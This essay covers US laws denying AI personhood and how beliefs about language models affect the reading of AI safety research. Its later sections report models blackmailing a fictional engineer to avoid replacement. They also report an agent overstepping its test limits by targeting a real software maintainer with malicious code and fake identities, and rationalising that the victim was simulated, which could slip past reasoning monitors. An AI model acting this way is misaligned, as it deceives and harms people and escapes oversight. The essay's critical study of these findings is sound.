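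The votes in both states closely followed party lines. By Liebman's count, Republicans in the two legislatures voted 162 to 5 for the laws, and Democrats voted 34 to 3 against them. The public may have partly disagreed with the laws. One witness in Utah cited a survey in which 60% of residents at least somewhat supported using rights of nature to protect the Great Salt Lake. Values and party predicted the legislators' votes very well, and a better understanding of language models would probably have changed few of them.

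Liebman directs an animal-law programme and opposes both statutes, so he has an interest in making their sponsors look foolish. The statutes' defenders have a respectable argument that judges who refuse to recognise animals as persons have repeatedly left the question to legislatures, and that Idaho and Utah acted on that view. The Idaho Freedom Foundation adds that people have a basic right to own and control animals, natural resources and technology, and that granting personhood to any of these would threaten that right. Liebman replies that legislators who rely on invented stories have not earned the courts' deference.

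### Ohio's declaration that AI is not sentient

The newer bills cover only AI. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts such proposals in twelve states since 2022 and lists Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee as having enacted them. Liebman reads North Dakota's law as only a general definition of "person". Tennessee's bill became law in April 2026 and excludes AI, software and all machines from the meaning of "person" in the state's code, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025).

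The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would do much more. It combines a claim about minds with rules on status and liability, and it is useful to consider the claim separately from the rules.

| Law or bill | On whether AI has a mind | On legal status | On who answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2022 | Nothing | No personhood | Nothing |
| Utah, 2024 | Nothing | No personhood, and courts may not recognise it | Nothing |
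| Tennessee, 2026 | Nothing | AI is not a "person" in state law | Nothing |
| Ohio HB 469 (proposed) | AI is "nonsentient", and nobody may consider it conscious in law | No personhood, marriage, property or company office | The owner or user, and the developer if a defect caused the harm |

The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* (2025) has not left its first committee. Its last listed hearing was on 13 November 2025.

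Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, has both religious and practical reasons for it. He told Evans (2025), in *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, that human beings are made in the image of God and that AI will "forever and always be non-sentient", however well it imitates people. He said a donkey that could speak would still not be human. He also wants courts to hold people responsible for what they do with AI and not let them shift the blame to a machine.

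The practical reason does not depend on the religious one. Suppose that a clinic's AI agent deletes patients' records. Under the bill, the clinic is liable for the harm because it employed the agent, the developer may also be liable if a design defect caused the deletion, and nobody can sue the agent. These rules would work just as well if the agent were conscious. Employers usually have to pay for mistakes that their clerks make at work, even though clerks are conscious. The tribunal that made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's error did not need a statute on sentience or a finding about what the chatbot was thinking.

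The liability clauses also have problems, which would affect far more lawsuits than the sentence on consciousness. The bill counts anyone who "creates" an AI system as its owner, which seems to include developers, yet it excuses developers from some kinds of misuse for which owners are liable. TechNet, an industry group, told the committee that existing law already covers defective products and that the new rules would be an "existential risk" for developers. Cory Scott of Cleveland State University supports the bill's aims but thinks its definition of AI would include spellcheckers and satellite navigation.

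That sentence is probably right about today's chatbots. Most of the AI researchers in Dreksler's survey thought it very unlikely that conscious AI already existed, but most also thought it probably would by 2100. Claggett's "forever" therefore contradicts what many of them expect. Their forecasts don't measure consciousness and could be wrong, but the question is still contested, and a vote in the Ohio legislature won't provide the missing evidence.

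A defender could answer that the bill declares AI nonsentient "for all purposes under the laws of this state" as a legal convenience, not a scientific claim. Laws often treat things as true for convenience, as when a court treats a corporation as a person. On this reading, the clause stops a company from arguing that its chatbot has a mind and made its own decision. This is the best case for the clause, but the clause on liability already blocks that argument, and Claggett plainly believes that his declaration is literally true.

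### Were the sponsors answering a public mistake?

Oklahoma lawmaker Cody Maynard sponsored a bill that would have denied AI any more rights than "a hammer". He complained of "a lot of confusion" because people were asking whether AI systems are sentient, according to Oklahoma Voice's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*. Philosophers and AI researchers ask the same question, so asking it is not a mistake. The Oklahoma House passed the bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but it then stalled in the Senate. Maynard said in HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) that he had needed to do "a lot of education" to explain why the state needed his bills, so he seems to have his own version of the deficit model.

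Elsewhere, the sponsors' reasons mostly concerned things people might do. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs* (2026) mentions companies that had appointed AI as chief executive, candidates who had tried to run a chatbot for office, and deaths linked to AI companions. A legal definition of "person" might keep a chatbot off a ballot, but it would not help a child who has become attached to one, because, as *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* points out, children form attachments regardless of state law.

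Critics of these laws worry most about what happens if the science changes. Tony Rost, in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), agrees that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness, but objects that none of the bills expires or requires a review if the evidence changes. He suggests a ten-year time limit, or a compulsory review if a body such as the National Academies reports that the evidence has shifted. Britain has a similar body, a standing committee that advises Parliament on animal sentience. Rost overstates when he writes that the laws close the question permanently, because a later legislature can repeal them by an ordinary vote. But Utah's law binds the courts until then, and legislators are seldom quick to repeal a law that doesn't bother voters.

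AI Frontiers argues that a ban on personhood could weaken accountability. If an AI agent that earns money and signs contracts causes a loss that no person intended or could have foreseen, the victim may find nobody at fault. If the agent could own property, a court could fine it, and the prospect of losing money or computing power might give it a reason to obey the law, as fines do for corporations. Scholars have proposed this kind of personhood, which does not require the agent to be conscious. AI Frontiers concedes that agents with property rights might accumulate wealth and power at everyone else's expense, and that a company could make millions of copies of its agents. It says today's language models probably should not have personhood.

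Ohio's bill would make the owner or user responsible for an unforeseen loss, whether or not the AI agent worked as intended. Idaho's and Utah's laws rule out liability for the AI itself but don't specify who is liable, so the victim has to find out.

A legislator who cares mainly about blame could write a narrower law. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) describes one such proposal, which Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat in Kentucky, announced in September 2026. It would confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability. People can vote for that even if they disagree about whether a chatbot could ever feel anything.

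## How beliefs about models affect the reception of safety research

Safety researchers can do most of their work without deciding whether a chatbot could ever feel anything. They put a model in a situation where it might do harm and record what it does. Much of this work concerns alignment, which the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits. But the people who read the results, and sometimes fund the work, have their own beliefs about what a model is.

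### Two ways to misread a test

Suppose a company uses a model as an agent, meaning that the software around the model carries out actions the model writes, such as sending an email. Researchers tell the agent to keep a project running, then let it find a message in which a manager plans to cancel the project. In 30 of 100 runs, the agent emails the manager a false warning that the client will sue.

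One reader dismisses the finding because he believes a language model only predicts text and so can't pursue a goal. He thinks the researchers have learned only that the model has processed a lot of office dramas. Another reader concludes that the agent cared about its project as a person would and lied to save it.

The manager still gets the email even if the first reader is right about where the behaviour came from. Lin points out that when software feeds the results of a model's actions back into its next prompt, the loop can work as a decision-making controller, although each step is still next-token prediction. In this modest sense, a system pursues a goal if it keeps working towards the same result and tries another way when one fails. A satnav does this when it reroutes after a wrong turn, and people don't think it wants to reach the destination.

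A reader who thinks the agent lied because it cares about its project, as an employee might, will make bad predictions. An employee who cared about her project would still care if somebody reworded her instructions. The agent might stop lying if the researchers deleted one sentence from its instructions, or it might lie just as often for a project with the opposite aim. The researchers can test both possibilities, and the results would be more useful to an employer than an opinion about the agent's feelings.

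If an agent sends a false message in 30 of 100 runs of a test scenario without being told to, a careful reader would report that result and whether the rate fell when the researchers changed the instructions. These are claims about the agent's behavior and its causes, and they leave open whether it has a mind. The reader can still object that the scenario was contrived. This is often a good objection to the test, and it doesn't depend on a belief about what models are.

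### Blackmail at an imaginary company

Anthropic first described its best-known safety finding in the document that accompanied its Claude 4 models in 2025. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4 emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. The programmer Simon Willison, who quotes the set-up in *Agentic Misalignment*, remarks that this unsurprisingly attracted a lot of media attention.

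Anthropic tested 16 models, including some from OpenAI, Google and Meta. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) describes a scenario in which a model threatened to tell an executive's wife and superiors about his affair unless he cancelled its shutdown. The executive and his company were fictional. The researchers wrote that models which normally refuse harmful requests "sometimes chose to blackmail", or did other harmful things, when their goals required it.

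Anthropic said the tests limited the models' choices to push them towards such acts (Fortune, 2025). The study is therefore evidence of what models can do when their options are restricted, but it doesn't show how often they would do it in ordinary workplace use. The researchers also argued that the consistent results across companies pointed to a general risk in models that act as agents. That seems reasonable, though the results may be consistent partly because every model faced similar scenarios and companies train on similar text.

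TechTalks wrote that the AI, "faced with an existential threat", chose to act against its operators. The researchers themselves used the word "chose", but "existential threat" describes the scenario as a person about to die would see it.

The headline of Analytics Vidhya's *AI Will Blackmail, Snitch, Even Kill For Its Hidden Agendas* changed "sometimes" to "will" and wrongly implied that the models' goals were hidden. The article itself explains that one scenario tested what models did when the company's new direction conflicted with their assigned goal, which was part of the experiment's design. Fear of death might explain the scenario about replacement, but it doesn't explain this one. To its credit, the article kept Anthropic's statement that the experiments involved no real people.

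Headlines like this one can produce both misreadings. Readers who believe the headline will worry about secret wishes, when the study raises more mundane questions about which goals companies give their agents, whose email the agents can read, and who approves the messages they send. Others, who know that a language model is trained to predict text, may rightly reject the idea of a hidden agenda and then reject the study too.

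### A cyber test that reached real people

In July 2026, AISI gave agents a security challenge in which they had to find protected data on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how some of them acted against real people and organisations on the internet. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. A human maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

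| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went wrong, or 21%. AISI's totals imply a rate of about 8% across all runs, so a reporter could make the problem look large or small by choosing which percentage to quote. Neither percentage predicts much about ordinary use. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

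AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, it also set up the task wrongly, so the prompt implied there was no solution within the rules. But some agents broke the limits even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly, and nobody had told any of them to deceive people.

ISPR's *AI agents create fake identities and deceive humans* (2026) lists Reuters, the Guardian, the BBC, CNN and CNBC among the outlets that covered the incident. Scientific American reported that the maintainer had rejected the code. Willison quoted AISI's doubt about how far the model had recognised that its targets were real.

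*AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026), an article for British civil servants, has a subheading that says the models "went rogue". TechSpot used the same phrase in its headline, *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* (2026). The phrase is fair if it means only that the agents exceeded their limits. But it also suggests that they had turned against their orders, whereas AISI's explanation is that the agent did this to complete its task. Officials will look for signs of disloyalty if they fear rebellion, but if their concern is excessive persistence, they will check whether the task can be done within the rules and what the agent can reach if it can't.

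Some coverage changed the facts. Cole (2026) wrote in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI Agents Used Fake Identities in UK Cyber Tests* that two AI systems had created fake profiles. In its public account, AISI describes one agent doing this, and attributes only two of the 19 unsanctioned actions to OpenAI's model. Alspach (2026) was closer to that account in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*, writing that an agent had decided, "apparently on its own", to deceive people.

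Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* played down the incident, saying that models don't necessarily go rogue on their own, but "you can set them up ...". AISI agrees that its choices helped enable the behaviour. But "set them up" suggests that the testers arranged the attack, when they had not foreseen it and had to stop it.

### Did the model know that the maintainer was real?

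AISI's staff returned to this question in October. During a long task, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before the worst act and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. They then let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation, where it could not harm anybody. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked it about the maintainer.

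After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when left to continue the task, it attacked in every run, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate of ignoring the instruction could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

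Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) treats the model as callous, as we would a person who said that an act would hurt someone and then did it anyway. The attacks that Mythos 5 continued in these tests were all simulated, but a reader could easily think that it had kept attacking a real person after a warning, because the headline also says that the attack continued "even when tests flagged the risk to real people".

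Järviniemi and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that the model's alignment training carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they say they would need details of the training to check this. If they are right, the question "did it know?" has no single answer, because what the model writes about the maintainer depends on whether someone has asked about him or left the model to work.

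Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would cause harm. The added evidence changed the answers but did not stop the attacks, so a company that tests an agent only by asking what it would do may get a reassuring answer from a dangerous agent. A reader who dismisses everything a model writes as mere text would miss this mismatch between answers and actions.

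The researchers also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave about the maintainer. For example, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as evidence that the maintainer was an AI agent, though human programmers use such assistants too. All of the bad arguments supported the conclusion that he was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Some weaker models made fewer of these arguments, so lack of ability does not explain the pattern.

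Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", in quotation marks. They think the bias probably favours finishing the task, but say this is hard to analyse and that their evidence about its origin in training is indirect. They also rely heavily on the models' accounts of themselves, which they can't fully verify. Even so, the finding matters for monitoring because companies use software to read a model's reasoning and flag trouble. If the model writes that the victim is imaginary, the monitor may let the attack pass. Anthropic found that its monitor would probably have missed a similar incident for this reason.

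In a larger test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra and 0.3% for the newer Mythos 5.1. The lower rate for Mythos 5.1 doesn't establish that Anthropic fixed the problem, because its newer models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs, and the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement is due to the difference. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain, because it wrote in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated. AISI recommends treating bad conduct as important evidence even when a model has noted that its surroundings may be simulated.

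### Whose words cause the confusion?

Some critics blame researchers, who have long described machines in human terms. Hou and colleagues review the critics' arguments. Emily Bender objects that the term "hallucination" may suggest that a model perceives things. Others fear that such language makes people overestimate AI and use it for serious work, such as police face recognition. The two cases give the critics some support, as the table shows.

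| Wording | Who used it | What it can suggest | What the tests support |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Chose to blackmail" | Anthropic's researchers | A deliberate, personal decision | Models wrote threats in some runs |
| "Hidden agendas" | Analytics Vidhya | Secret desires | One scenario gave models a goal that conflicted with the company's |
| "Believed" that no permitted solution existed | AISI | An inner conviction | The prompt was faulty, and the agent acted accordingly |
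| "Went rogue" | Dunton and TechSpot | Rebellion | Agents broke limits while pursuing their task |
| "Showed no mercy" | Tech Times UK | A refusal to spare a victim | The model attacked in simulations despite answering that this would do harm |

Researchers can reply that the alternatives to words like "deceive" and "goal" are often worse. Mythos 5 sent a maintainer messages under the names of people who did not exist. Whatever went on inside the model, the maintainer can learn what he needs to know from the word "deceive". "Produced text inconsistent with the identity of its source" would be more cautious, but he might not realise from it that he should be on his guard. Words like "goal" also help people predict what an agent will do when its first attempt fails.

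The October paper is more careful than the August post. It mostly reports what the model "stated", while the post asked what the agent "understood" or "believed". Yet the headline about mercy appeared five days after AISI published the careful version. This is only one headline, but it suggests that researchers can't prevent the second misreading just by choosing better verbs.

Hou and colleagues also note that the critics largely assume, without testing, that human-sounding language changes what readers think. They found little immediate effect in their own experiment, and Inie and colleagues had earlier found that such language did not affect people's trust in AI products overall. Neither result settles the question for safety research. The texts in Hou's main comparison were neutral explanations, and a phrase like "the model blackmailed him" might affect readers more than "how they think"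 did.

Safety research may also influence what people believe about models. After reading warnings of catastrophe, people in Hou's experiment described a chatbot conversation in slightly more human terms than before. The evidence is weak, with a Bayes factor of 2.7, and nobody had edited the warnings to remove human-sounding language. If the effect is real, an alarming finding could encourage people to think of models as having minds, even when the finding is described in neutral language.

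### What the public would pay for

Eom and colleagues surveyed Americans in October 2025 and found that about 61% at least somewhat supported research involving AI. Support was lower for industry funding of such research (52%) and for federal funding (47%, with 32% opposed). The researchers did not ask about safety research, which people might instead support because they distrust AI. Respondents tended to rank safety, transparency and accountability among the principles that should guide AI development, but they did not have to give anything up to choose a principle from a list.

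In the same survey, about 42% agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", and 33% disagreed. This bears on the first misreading, because someone who believes the statement may read about the cyber test and assume that somebody told the agent to deceive the maintainer. But the statement is ambiguous, because AISI did tell the agent to solve the challenge. About 70% of respondents also expected the use of AI in science and technology to have unintended harmful consequences, so at least 11% held both views. They may well have been thinking of a machine that follows instructions too literally, which describes some safety findings fairly well.

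Governments already fund some safety research. In February 2026, AISI announced 60 alignment research projects and put the total funding from its coalition of partners at £27 million. Nothing in the notice connects the funding to the blackmail headlines, which had appeared eight months earlier. The funding cannot have been a response to the cyber incident, which happened five months after the announcement.

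### What officials took from the findings

British politicians responded to the summer's incidents within weeks. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), science committee chair Chi Onwurah questioned the AI minister about an earlier incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. She asked whether companies had to report such incidents, whether their pre-release tests were good enough, and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. A minister could answer these questions without a theory of what the agents wanted.

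The second half of Onwurah's letter was about trust in institutions. The chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, had taken a lobbying job with Anthropic and planned to remain chair. Onwurah asked how the government would protect ARIA's independence. The sheep farmers in Wynne's study had also judged scientific advice partly by whether they trusted the institutions giving it.

The minister, Kanishka Narayan, updated Parliament three days later. In *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), he said AI agents had taken consequential actions "beyond what their operators intended", which describes their behaviour. He also cited an AISI measurement that the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, more than a fivefold increase each year. He said that the agent alone had decided how to go about its task. This was true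 of the individual steps, but a listener might not guess from it that AISI had left internet access open and, in some runs, given the agent a faulty prompt.

*UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* (Collins, 2026) reports that by October Narayan wanted more done about unauthorised activity by agents. *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI told MPs more incidents might come, and said of rogue AI, "I cannot assure the committee". The committee got a candid answer despite the loaded word "rogue".

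These exchanges are a favourable case for safety research, because AISI is part of the government that used its results. AISI also coordinated the interim international report on AI safety in 2024, so its staff have helped summarise the field as well as contribute to it. Legislators could use the 2026 edition's finding about the growing role of later training when they decide which models a law should cover. The proposals in Congress for mandatory evaluations use the researchers' testing method.

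None of this evidence isolates the effect of misconceptions. Official letters and statements do not record what their writers believe about language models, and neither Eom nor Hou and their colleagues measured whether a false belief changes what people do with a safety finding. A researcher could teach a randomly chosen half of a group of legislators' advisers how software turns a model's text into actions, then give the whole group the same summary of the cyber test. If the informed half recommended different rules or a different budget, the misconception would have affected the advice. Varying the summary's wording as well would show whether "believed" and "rogue" affect people who know how an agent works.

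The clearest example of a mistaken belief affecting safety work comes from AISI. Its testers did not tell the agents to stay off the open internet or avoid deceiving people, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. They had accepted the risk of open access with earlier, weaker models, and AISI admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. The testers were specialists, so teaching them about tokens would not have prevented the mistake. AISI is now tightening its network controls, adding monitors that can block an action as it happens, and checking that each task can be solved within the rules.
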